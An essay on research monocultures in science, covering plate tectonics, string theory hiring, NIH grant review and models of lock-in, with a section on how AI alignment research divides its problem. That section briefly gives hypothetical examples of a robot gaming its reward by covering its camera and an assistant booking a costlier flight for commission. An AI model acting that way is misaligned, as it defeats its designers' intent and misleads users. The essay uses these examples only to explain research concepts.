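# Research monocultures in other fields and what they suggest for AI alignment

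## What a research monoculture is and how to measure one

A research monoculture is a field in which one approach gets most of the funding, jobs and prestige, whether or not that approach is correct. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop species is efficient but leaves the crop exposed to any pest that feeds on it. Sociologists and philosophers of science use the term, sometimes as "epistemic monoculture" or "scientific monoculture", when they study how a field comes to concentrate on one line of work and how that affects discovery.

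Research can concentrate on one theory before the evidence supports it, but in geology the evidence came first. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in the early twentieth century that continents move, and most American geologists dismissed him. In 1963 the British geophysicists Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews made a testable prediction: if new sea floor spreads outward from mid-ocean ridges and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the rock on the two sides of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes. Ships towing magnetometers found them. According to Eos (2016), the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, researchers at a 1966 meeting in New York showed a symmetrical pattern going back more than ten million years. Dated volcanic rocks and cores of ocean sediment gave the same sequence of reversals. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes in *Continental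 Drift* that by the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

Adherents of string theory, which treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings, held a large share of the posts in particle theory for years, although no experiment had tested what sets the theory apart. Geology since the 1970s fits the definition of a monoculture at least as well, since a department is unlikely to hire someone who thinks the continents don't move. The term is therefore neutral. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, uses the sociologist Stephen Cole's distinction between a science's "core" of settled facts and its "frontier", where many claims compete. Plate tectonics gained its resources as it moved into the core, whereas string theory gained them while still on the frontier.

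### Agreeing on an answer and agreeing on a framing

An approach can dominate a field by supplying the answer that most people accept, or by supplying the framing, which is a shared view of what the main question is and what would count as an answer. A dominant answer is easy to spot because textbooks state it and dissenters can name what they reject. A dominant framing can be harder to notice because people may disagree strongly while all taking it for granted.

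The long American resistance to continental drift had something of each. Oreskes attributes it to commitments that Americans had formed before the debate began. One was an answer, a model in which mountains float on denser material below. The model had predicted gravity effects across the United States with high precision, and drift seemed to contradict it. The others concerned method. Geologists held that the present is the key to the past, and drift made the present only one arrangement of the continents among many. They also prized weighing several hypotheses at once, and this ideal of pluralism helped keep out a rival theory that was largely right, because Wegener looked to them like a man who had chosen his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Oreskes rejects the standard explanation, that nobody could say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had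 proposed convection currents in the Earth's mantle, many geologists read him, and his account is close to the one that geologists now accept.

According to Eos, the American holdouts simply felt that the scientific evidence was lacking. The two accounts are compatible because what people accept as evidence depends partly on their framing. For the same reason, people who share a framing find it hard to test.

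A shared framing is not necessarily bad. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research made its most dramatic progress after it let outside funders set its agenda and judge it by narrow measures. In their account, this also led the field to neglect work that those measures did not reward.

### Ways of knowing and kinds of knower

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett draw a different distinction in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They are concerned with how AI tools affect science at large, but their distinction applies to any field.

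In what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions and deciding when an answer is good enough pushes the others to the margin. Their example comes from social science. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on self-report measures, which are easy to put on a web page, and less on observing behaviour. Nobody had shown that self-report was the better guide, but it suited the cheap method, and researchers changed their questions to fit. Messeri and Crockett add that people in such a field are prone to an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which they believe they are searching all testable hypotheses when they are searching only those their tools can test. A dominant framing has a similar effect.

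A monoculture of knowers is a lack of variety in researchers' standpoints, meaning their training, social position and experience, and the assumptions that go with these. Messeri and Crockett argue that when scientists came mostly from one demographic group, they mistook their shared standpoint for a neutral one, and that the mistake became visible only once other people joined. The two kinds of monoculture need not occur together, since a field could recruit from every country and train everyone in one method, or a small, socially uniform group could use a dozen methods.

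The evidence for the two ideas is uneven. On monocultures of knowers, Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which teams more diverse in ethnicity and gender produced more heavily cited work, though citations partly measure prestige. On monocultures of knowing, they argue mostly from examples. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulate this second kind in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Each simulated research team has a list of yes-or-no decisions about how to do its work, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. Teams improve by changing a decision, copying a more successful neighbour, or asking an AI system. When the system gave every team the same advice, the community gained only if the problem split easily into separate parts and the teams relied on the advice in moderation. Otherwise they converged too early and did worse in the long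 run. Advice fitted to each team's situation helped across a wider range of conditions. A simulation like this can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often real laboratories behave this way.

### Shares of hires, grants, papers and citations

Most attempts to measure concentration start from a share: the fraction of new posts, grant money, papers or citations that goes to one approach.

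Hiring is the best guide to a field's future, because a permanent post can last for decades and its holder trains students. But a small field makes few appointments a year, so two or three can change a speciality's share a lot. Counting people by speciality when they are hired also misses later changes of subject and leaves out everyone who gave up and went elsewhere.

Grant records have the advantage of measuring research in money, but they cover only part of the work, sometimes a surprisingly small part. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) reports a finding that most of Britain's influential health scientists have no funding from the country's top three public and charity funders. An approach could therefore dominate those funders' grants and still be only one of several that scientists are pursuing.

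There are enough papers to give a large sample, but counting them favors approaches that yield short, quick papers over one that yields a long paper every four years. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes barriers that limit which approaches can appear in top journals or win money from central funding bodies, and such barriers make the alternatives look weaker in the publication record than they are. Citations measure attention, so a refutation adds to the total just as an endorsement does. They may also be distributed unfairly. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which scholars from minority groups made more innovative contributions, but other scientists took up those contributions less.

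All four measures can also mislead because an approach's share of a field can fall even as the approach grows. Koch and Peterson use the word monoculture because deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks on data, grew at the expense of other lines of AI research. Messeri and Crockett also include the loss of alternatives in their definition. But if a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 and one approach's share falls from half to a tenth, that approach has doubled from 50 people to 100. Its share does not show whether 100 people are enough to do the work.

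### The effective number of approaches

The leader's share also leaves out how the remainder divides. Political scientists met the same difficulty when they asked how many parties a country really has, and in 1979 Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera published a solution that transfers easily to research. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, gives the formula: square each party's share, add the squares, and divide one by the total. With approaches in place of parties, and *p* for each approach's share,

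effective number of approaches = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The effective number is the number of equal-sized approaches that would give the same concentration. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains that "effective" here means "in effect", not "successful". The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which economists have long used to measure market concentration. It equals the chance that two researchers picked at random work on the same approach.

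If a field has four approaches with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. These add up to 0.52, and 1/0.52 is about 1.9. Four equal shares of 25 per cent would give 1/0.25, which is 4, and a single approach with the whole field would give 1. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the largest approach in the first example has seven times the share of each of the others but contributes forty-nine times as much to the sum.

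A field split evenly between two approaches would score 2, almost the same as 1.9, yet it is a very different place to work from a field where one approach has 70 per cent. It therefore helps to report the leader's share beside the index. The index also barely registers small approaches, as Greene and Bevan (2013) argue in *How Many Parties?*. If one of the 10 per cent approaches splits into ten of 1 per cent each, the field goes from four approaches to thirteen, but the index rises only from 1.92 to 1.96. That is a serious defect for someone who thinks the next breakthrough will come from a small group in an unfashionable department. An alternative based on entropy, which van Dam (2019) uses in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, gives small approaches more weight and rises from 2.6 to 3.2 after the same split.

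The choice of formula matters less than the choice of categories. Here are the same researchers, doing the same work, under five ways of sorting them:

| How the researchers are sorted | Shares (per cent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One framing covers everyone | 100 | 1 |
| The leading approach and "other" | 70, 30 | 1.7 |
| Four approaches | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.9 |
| The leading approach split into two schools | 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 3.6 |
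| The leading approach split into seven programmes | ten shares of 10 | 10 |

A critic of the leading approach will tend to sort research into a few broad categories, while a defender, who knows how bitterly the seven programmes disagree, will tend to use narrower ones. Both choices are legitimate, so an effective number means little unless its author states the categories. A comparison over time needs the same categories throughout.

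One limitation of the index is that it treats all approaches as equally different. Van Dam separates three components of diversity: variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the shares fall) and disparity (how unlike the types are). The effective number captures variety and balance but not disparity. According to Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, captures only balance, so a field split evenly between two approaches scores the same as one split evenly among twenty.

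To account for disparity, van Dam counts overlapping features. In his illustration, three industries of equal size each employ three occupations. They count as 3 industries if they have no occupations in common, 2.08 if all three share one occupation, and 1.89 if each pair shares a different one. Applied to research approaches and their assumptions, the method gives a rough correction for rivals that resemble each other. However, the arrangement that scores 2.08 is more vulnerable to shared error than the one that scores 1.89, because all three approaches fail if their common assumption is false. When each pair shares a different assumption, one false assumption leaves at least one approach unaffected.

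### Alignment and its decompositions

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The word's meaning has changed somewhat. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this work from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were thinking about machines far more capable than people, to a technical agenda in which alignment is often a formal property that researchers check with benchmarks (shared test sets and scores).

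A decomposition divides the alignment problem into subproblems that people can work on separately. One widely used decomposition distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want, from inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that objective and not something that merely correlated with it in training. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how little dirt its camera records may learn to cover the camera, which is an outer failure. If the reward is sound but all the dirt in training was in kitchens, the robot may learn to head for kitchens, which is an inner failure.

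Another decomposition separates intent (whether a system is trying to do what its user wants) from competence (whether it is able to). An assistant that books a more expensive flight because the airline pays commission fails on intent, and one that confuses the time zones fails on competence. The two decompositions divide failures differently. The robot in the kitchen could be described as a competent seeker of kitchens or an incompetent cleaner, and the choice of description affects what a researcher would try next.

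Dividing a problem helps when the parts are fairly independent. In their simulated problems, Fazelpour and colleagues measure a part's independence as the fraction of its decisions' dependencies that stay inside that part. Teams can solve the parts separately when this fraction is high, but when it is low, the best solution to one part may make the overall solution worse. Alignment has no list of decisions to count, so whether its usual parts are separable is debatable.

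People in alignment cite cases such as string theory because they have to choose how to divide their problem before anyone knows whether that division will work, and older fields show what can follow from such an early choice. People disagree about how well the comparison fits. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an online essay, claims that most of the field works on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks. A commenter in the forum thread *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* doubts that the field is as much of a monoculture as its critics suggest.

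## How funding, hiring and peer review turn a small lead into dominance

An approach with a small early lead can come to dominate a field without anyone intending it, because the researchers who do well in one round of grants and appointments help decide the next. Good results bring grants, grants pay for students, some of those students get permanent posts, and people with posts review the next applications. The early lead may come from merit, luck, or a problem that happened to yield quick results, and little in the later steps distinguishes between these causes.

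### One turn of the loop

US biomedical research is a convenient place to follow this loop because economists have studied the records of its main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Danielle Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) describes how NIH awards its standard project grant, which averages 1.7 million dollars over three to five years. NIH turns down more than 80 per cent of its applicants.

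Grant applications must include such strong preliminary results that researchers often apply with nearly finished work. A laboratory that already has a grant can use it to produce results for the next one, while a group with a rival approach and no grant must find the money elsewhere. Funders can break this cycle with seed grants, which pay for early work before there are results to show.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research finding that researchers abandon between a third and a half of their rejected grant proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. Dissenting Alzheimer's researchers have also reported rejections.

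A grant pays for doctoral students and junior researchers, who learn the laboratory's methods and usually start their own careers using them. Students also consider their prospects. In Love's article *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less into their research and applications. In an American Economic Association summary of her work, she says that an outsider might never enter a field that looks "clubby". The leading approach can therefore gain recruits before any committee has rejected anyone. People can still change approach after their training, but they give up part of what they have learned.

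Li notes that most biomedical researchers need NIH grants to run a laboratory, pay salaries and earn tenure. A department that hires people it expects to win grants therefore counts the grant panels' judgement a second time. Departments can avoid this if they have money of their own, or if several funders with different tastes support the field. Slow turnover in permanent posts delays a new leader's rise but also keeps an old leader in place. This is one reason economists have studied what happens to fields after prominent scientists die.

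Scientists who get posts then become reviewers. NIH has roughly 180 standing review committees, each with its own theme and 15 to 30 active scientists serving four-year terms. Applicants may suggest a committee and usually get it, but most have only one or two suitable choices. A minority approach can escape the judgement of the leading approach's adherents only if it has a committee of its own. NIH then funds applications almost entirely in order of score, so its officials rarely correct an imbalance.

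### How fast a lead can grow

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real field. Two approaches have equal merit, and the leader has a share *s* of the grants. Its share in the next round is

next share = sᵍ / (sᵍ + (1 − s)ᵍ)

The exponent *g* sets how strongly an approach's present share affects its grant funding. If *g* is 1, grants are proportional to present shares, so the shares stay the same. If *g* is above 1, the larger approach gets more than its proportional share, and if *g* is below 1, it gets less, as might happen when a funder sets money aside for small approaches.

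| Round | Leader's share, g = 0.5 | Leader's share, g = 1 | Leader's share, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | 53 | 60 | 71 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 51 | 60 | 89 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 96 |

With *g* at 1.5, the effective number of approaches falls from 1.9 to 1.1 in five rounds, even though the approaches do not differ in merit. A smaller lead takes longer to grow. A leader that starts with 51 per cent has 58 per cent after five rounds and 91 per cent after ten. If a round lasts as long as an NIH grant, five rounds take fifteen to twenty-five years, less than one career.

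A simple voting rule gives almost the same result as an exponent of 1.5. Suppose a funder draws panels of three reviewers at random from the field, and each panel gives its grant to whichever approach most of its members work on. When the field is split 60 to 40, the leader has a majority on 65 per cent of the panels. If each round's winners supply the next round's reviewers, the leader's share rises to 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent in the following rounds. Larger panels would increase the lead faster, since the leader would have a majority on 68 per cent of panels of five in the first round. With a single reviewer for each grant, the leader's share would stay at 60 per cent.

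A better rival can still win in this model, but it has to be better by a growing margin. Let *m* be the factor by which the rival's greater merit multiplies its odds of winning a grant. To hold its share, the rival needs

m = (s / (1 − s))ᵍ⁻¹

With *g* at 1.5, this is 1.2 when the leader has 60 per cent of the grants, 2 when it has 80 per cent and 3 when it has 90 per cent. Lock-in, when an early lead sustains itself and no longer depends on merit, therefore sets in gradually. A modest advantage that would have been enough for the rival in the first round is too small a few rounds later.

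### How reviewers treat work close to their own

The panel example assumes that reviewers vote for their own approach. Studies of actual grant review give a more mixed picture.

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school for seed grants to study hormone-related disease. The competition drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, all accomplished medical scientists, which gave 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured how close each proposal was to the evaluator's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

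The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. That is a large difference, since the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 points after adjusting for each evaluator's generosity and each proposal's general standing. Because assignment was random, closeness itself caused the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. They found little sign of professional rivalry, since the effect rose steadily with closeness and did not jump for the nearest competitors. If this holds elsewhere, it slows the loop, because reviewers from the leading approach would be hardest on their own colleagues.

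In the same experiment, Boudreau and colleagues also examined how novelty affected scores, measuring it as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Using the 689 scores for which they had enough information about the authors, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel. However, scores rose with small amounts of novelty, and the fall came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

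Very novel proposals may in fact be worse on average. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) describes the novelty result as a pattern, not a causal effect, because nobody can change how novel a proposal is while keeping its quality the same. A minority approach also isn't necessarily novel. If a few groups have pursued it for thirty years, it has its own literature, so its keyword pairs would count as familiar.

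Li's study of NIH, by contrast, suggests that reviewers favour applicants whose work is close to their own. She linked almost 100,000 applications to their review committees, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of "permanent" members, who have more influence than temporary ones. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that these applicants were statistically similar in quality. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter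 of a standard deviation. Li also quotes a reviewer who admits to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a group, while the medical school's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. The studies also measured closeness differently, one by citations and the other by shared topics. The loop depends on whether reviewer and applicant are on the same side of a dispute within their field. Neither study recorded this, so neither gives a value for *g*.

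The choice of reviewers seems to matter a great deal. Boudreau's review finds that payments, deadlines and training changed reviewers' behaviour but hardly changed their judgements, while using a different reviewer often changed the judgement. In the medical school's competition, ranking proposals only by the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

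Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at rejecting poor work than at ranking good work. When separate panels judge the same proposals, they mostly agree on the weak ones and disagree near the funding cutoff. A slight preference for the leading approach therefore matters more when budgets are tight. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the preference adds a fifth of a standard deviation to the leading approach's scores. If half of the rival approach's applicants succeed, 58 per cent of the leader's do, a success rate 16 per cent higher. If only one in six of the rival's applicants succeeds, 22 per cent of the leader's do, a success rate a third higher.

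### When reviewers favour an approach because they know it is better

Defenders of a dominant approach can argue that reviewers prefer it because they understand it and have good reason to think it is better. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) supports this argument. It finds that reviewers are both more biased and better informed about work in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that committees' funding decisions tracked later citations more closely when reviewers had cited the applicant's work. According to Li's 2013 draft of the paper, treating these applicants as strangers would lower the quality of NIH-supported research by two to three per cent.

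Li measured quality by publications and citations, which she could do even for failed applications because researchers often published the proposed work anyway. This is a sensible way to test whether reviewers favour work that their field will later find useless, so her result is good evidence against crude favouritism. It cannot show whether the whole field is mistaken, because in a monoculture most citations come from people who share the leading approach. Her result is therefore only weak evidence about whether a dominant approach deserves its position.

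Expertise could drive the loop even if reviewers were unbiased. Reviewers who know a subject well can tell its best proposals from its average ones, while those who know little about it tend to guess that every proposal is near the average. Suppose two approaches produce equally good proposals, and reviewers' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 for the approach they know and 0.5 for the other. If a proposal needs an estimate 0.8 above the average to win, about 16 per cent of the familiar proposals succeed but only about 5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Boudreau and colleagues did not find this effect in their competition, where distant evaluators' scores varied as widely as those of close ones. But all their evaluators were medical researchers at one institution, and they caution that the distances between separate fields may be larger.

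### Settling too early on shared evidence

Honest scientists can settle on the wrong approach even when funding plays no part. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who share their results and want only to use the better method (*The communication structure of epistemic communities*, 2007).

His model can be described as doctors choosing between two treatments. The doctors know that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses it if that belief is above one half. After every round, the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. The old treatment gives no information about the new one, so if every doctor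 goes back to the old treatment, they get no more evidence and the mistake becomes permanent.

Suppose a doctor who is 52 per cent sure that the new treatment is better gives it to 1,000 patients, and it works for 480 of them. A result that poor comes up about one time in ten, even though the treatment really is better. Her belief drops to 48 per cent and she goes back to the old treatment. If every doctor sees her result, everyone whose belief was below 54 per cent will also go back, unless other results offset it. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbours, only she and her neighbours see the unlucky result, and the others carry on testing.

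Zollman compared rings with fully connected groups and with wheels, which are rings with a central doctor in contact with everyone. More contact made groups settle faster but less likely to settle on the better treatment. He extended the model in 2010 and found that strong initial beliefs could also protect a group, because stubborn doctors kept testing after a bad run. Temporary disagreement therefore helped these groups, but combining stubbornness with limited contact was harmful, because the doctors never agreed.

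Other models produce lock-in in different ways. In *Better than Best*, a group works on a problem similar to the one Fazelpour and colleagues used, in which many decisions affect one another. When everyone copies the best solution available, the group can get stuck with a poor one, and it does better when people adopt solutions that are merely better than their own. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) adds social pressure by giving scientists a preference for doing what their neighbours do. A scientist may then stay with the local favourite even when her evidence favours something else, so her colleagues learn nothing about the alternative.

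Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the 1870s, doctors spent decades investigating two possible causes, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a standard stain that does not show the relevant species well. Most researchers then gave up on the bacterial theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In Zollman's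 view nobody behaved unreasonably. Palmer's study was careful, and it persuaded so many researchers that few kept working on the bacterial theory and could have found the mistake.

Researchers who used digital text analysis to reexamine the medical literature question whether Palmer's paper was as crucial as the usual story suggests. They argue that the ulcer case does not show harm from a free flow of information, and that other examples of such harm may be hard to find.

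The model's result also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports at least 10,000 runs of Zollman's simulations for each setting, with success rates for the better treatment from 50.1 to 70 per cent and groups of 4 to 100. Limited contact helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and very little difference between the treatments. Otherwise it slowed learning. The size of the difference matters because, if the new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients will wrongly suggest that it is worse than the old one, compared with fewer than one batch in a thousand if it works 55 per cent of the time.

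Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the model describes something that could happen in a real community, but they argue that hard problems have better remedies than keeping scientists uninformed. One is to collect larger batches of data, which removes the danger in the model. The funding loop may make this remedy hard to use. As money and students leave a minority approach, fewer people test it, and in smaller studies, so a run of unlucky results is more likely to make researchers abandon it.

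## String theory and the hiring of particle theorists

In string theory, strings can vibrate in many ways, and each appears as a different particle. One vibration would be a quark and another a graviton, the supposed carrier of gravity. In *String and M-theory*, a reply to critics, the string theorist Michael Duff (2011) says that the main attraction is a consistent quantum theory of gravity, which physicists had long wanted. The mathematics requires nine dimensions of space, so six of them would have to be curled up too small to see.

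The strings would be around 10⁻³³ centimetres across, about a hundred billion billion times smaller than a proton. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, says that physicists will probably never detect anything so small. The theory also has a vast number of solutions, each describing a universe with different particles and forces, and nobody knows how to pick out ours, a difficulty known as the "landscape" problem. Experimenters can look for things the theory suggests, such as supersymmetric particles, which would be heavier partners of the known ones. They have found none so far, but this doesn't rule out the theory, because the partners could be too heavy for any existing machine to make.

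### The surges of 1984 and the mid-1990s

Physicists first developed strings around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and most of them lost interest when a better theory of that force appeared. Lindley reports in *Strung Out* that the few who carried on had trouble finding university posts. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that anomalies, mathematical inconsistencies that ruin many quantum theories, cancel out in certain versions of string theory. The physicist Sean Carroll writes in *The String Theory Backlash* (2006), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, that theorists had known for ten years that string theory contained gravity, but most expected it to fail as other candidates had. After the 1984 result they rushed to learn it.

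*Subjectifying objectivity* (Gilbert and Loveridge, 2020), a sociological study of quantum gravity research, quotes a physicist who had thought that theorists should discuss what the next accelerator might find. In the autumn of 1984, the physicist visited Edward Witten, who had just received the Green–Schwarz paper. Witten worked out on a blackboard what shape the hidden dimensions would need to have, and the physicist decided to work on string theory seriously. The first surge of interest in string theory therefore followed a real mathematical result, at a time when string theorists held too few posts to help one another much in hiring.

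By the early 1990s there were five consistent string theories, which was a problem for a proposed theory of everything. In 1995 theorists realised that the five were probably limiting cases of one deeper theory in eleven dimensions, which they called M-theory. Soon afterwards string theorists derived Stephen Hawking's formula for the entropy of certain kinds of black hole by counting their microscopic states. Then Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory with gravity can be exactly equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary of the same space. Departments began hiring string theorists in large numbers.

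### What the job rumour site recorded

In 1994 John Terning and Michael Dugan, two postdoctoral researchers frustrated with the job market, started a website to track who was getting interviews and jobs in particle theory, according to Physics Today's *Rumor mills spread word on who's hot and who's hiring*. Erich Poppitz, a physicist at the University of Toronto, used the site to count first-time faculty hires in the United States and Canada from 1994 to 2017. In 1999 departments hired more string theorists than all other particle theorists combined. A participant in Physics Forums' *Sociology of Physics* averaged Poppitz's counts over three-year periods and added later entries from the site. The last column is calculated from the other two.

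| Period | Particle theory hires per year | String theory hires per year | String theory's share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50 |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33 |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26 |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| 2014 | 9 | 1 | 11 |

Single years vary a lot. An earlier Physics Forums table lists one string hire in 2011, one in 2012 and, provisionally, four in 2013. But the overall fall, from about 27 of 54 hires in the first period to about 6 of 39 in 2008–2010, is too large to be chance. From the mid-2000s to 2017 the share moved between a tenth and a quarter. Poppitz's count ends in 2017, and nobody seems to have continued it.

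String theory's share of new posts had almost halved by 2005–2007, so several events often blamed for its decline came too late to have started it. The best-known books against string theory appeared in 2006, the recession that cut hiring began in 2008, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva that failed to find supersymmetric particles, produced its first important results after 2010. Any of these may have hastened the decline or prevented a recovery. Lindley wrote in his review of the 2006 books that it was hard to get a job in a leading theory department without doing string theory, but by then about three-quarters of new posts in the field were going to people who did not work on it.

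If hiring simply rewarded the larger group, a lead of this size ought to have grown. One reason it did not may be that particle theorists do not control the posts. Woit (2012), a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a leading critic of string theory, notes in *Latest from the Rumor Mill* that when a particle theorist retires, the physics department may give the job to another field. A department's other physicists can therefore act as a check that a grant panel drawn from a single speciality lacks. But they did not necessarily favour variety. Woit complains that departments had merely moved to other "hot" topics, and that someone working outside the narrow mainstream still had no chance of a permanent post.

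### Who counts as a string theorist

Poppitz decided for himself which hires counted as string theorists. Commenting on Woit in *Particle Theory Job Market*, he explained that he sorted hires into three groups: string theory; lattice theory, which calculates the behaviour of quarks numerically; and everything else, including cosmology and phenomenology, the branch that makes predictions for experiments. He sometimes split a person between groups, and admitted that this was subjective. For 2009 he counted two string theorists among nine hires. Woit could only guess who they were, and his candidates for the second were someone who calculated particle collisions with ordinary quantum theory and someone who worked on supersymmetry.

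Such broad categories also distort the effective number of approaches. If string theory counts as one approach and the rest of particle theory as another, the effective number falls from 2 in 1999–2001 to 1.4 in 2008–2010, which wrongly suggests that concentration grew.

The site also missed some jobs. One physicist pointed out that it left out particle theorists hired through the equivalent site for nuclear theory. The string theorist Frederik Denef said three postdocs from his group had found faculty jobs the previous year, in Alberta, Austin and Milan. Such omissions make the totals too low, but they would explain the falling share only if string theorists increasingly found work in places the site did not cover. That is possible, since Denef and others thought European universities were still hiring them.

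Matthew von Hippel, a physicist who has worked on particle collisions, examined Poppitz's chart in a 2024 post on his blog 4gravitons, *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* He points out that most talks at Strings, the field's main annual conference, use nothing unique to string theory. An earlier post, *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016), explains that many string theorists use strings to understand the quantum theories that already describe known particles, which is useful whether or not the world is made of strings. He looked for statistics on how many people do each kind of work, but nobody seemed to collect them.

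Von Hippel thinks the string theory hiring boom of the late 1990s was a fad that critics have treated as permanent. He says "string friendliness" has lasted. People who made their names in string theory remain respected, so the topics they turn to become popular and their students find jobs more easily. Other physicists know them as colleagues and borrow their methods, but are sceptical of rival approaches to quantum gravity. Von Hippel says the usual objections to these approaches are often wrong, but are simplified versions of better objections that their proponents cannot answer. He understands why people working on these approaches feel that their opponents still run the field.

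Friendliness of this kind is hard to count because it is more like a shared framing than a shared answer. Von Hippel reports his own observation and gives no figures. One could test the idea by checking whether the students and collaborators of leading string theorists get more posts than equally productive people elsewhere, whatever their topic. Poppitz's categories cannot show this, so although his figures are good evidence that string theory stopped dominating new appointments, they are weak evidence about who influences those appointments.

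### The complaints of 2006 and the replies

Woit's *Not Even Wrong* and Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* both appeared in 2006. Neither author wanted to ban string theory. Smolin, a physicist who works mainly on other approaches to quantum gravity, says in *Response to Criticism* that he has written 18 papers on string theory and considers it one of several promising approaches. He also regrets the jacket of *The Trouble with Physics*, which called the theory "a colossal failure". Duff attacks the jacket at length in his reply, so part of the dispute concerns a claim that Smolin does not defend.

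Both critics complained that string theory makes no prediction that a feasible experiment could refute. Duff replies that it has often taken a long time to test good theories. Einstein and two colleagues described quantum entanglement in 1935, John Bell found a way to test it in 1964, and Alain Aspect did the experiment in 1982. Duff says that if physicists rejected every idea that went ten years without proof, they would also have had to reject gravitational waves and the Higgs boson. Experimenters have since found both, which strengthens his case for patience, but they have not found extra dimensions or supersymmetry, which are also on his list. Most of his examples are theories that succeeded, so they show that a true theory can go unconfirmed for a long time, but not how often unconfirmed theories turn out to be true.

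Duff adds that string theory's rivals have no firm predictions either. He went through Smolin's account of loop quantum gravity, the best-known alternative, and found only hints and promises. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace string theory, but Smolin proposed supporting several unproven approaches at once.

On the landscape problem, Smolin accepts that there may be many possible universes but insists that theorists must still find a way to make refutable predictions. Duff answers that any final theory will have to explain why our universe has its particular forces and particles, and that no rival theory can do this. Loop quantum gravity, however, is meant to describe only gravity, so Duff's requirement applies mainly to theories that claim to explain everything.

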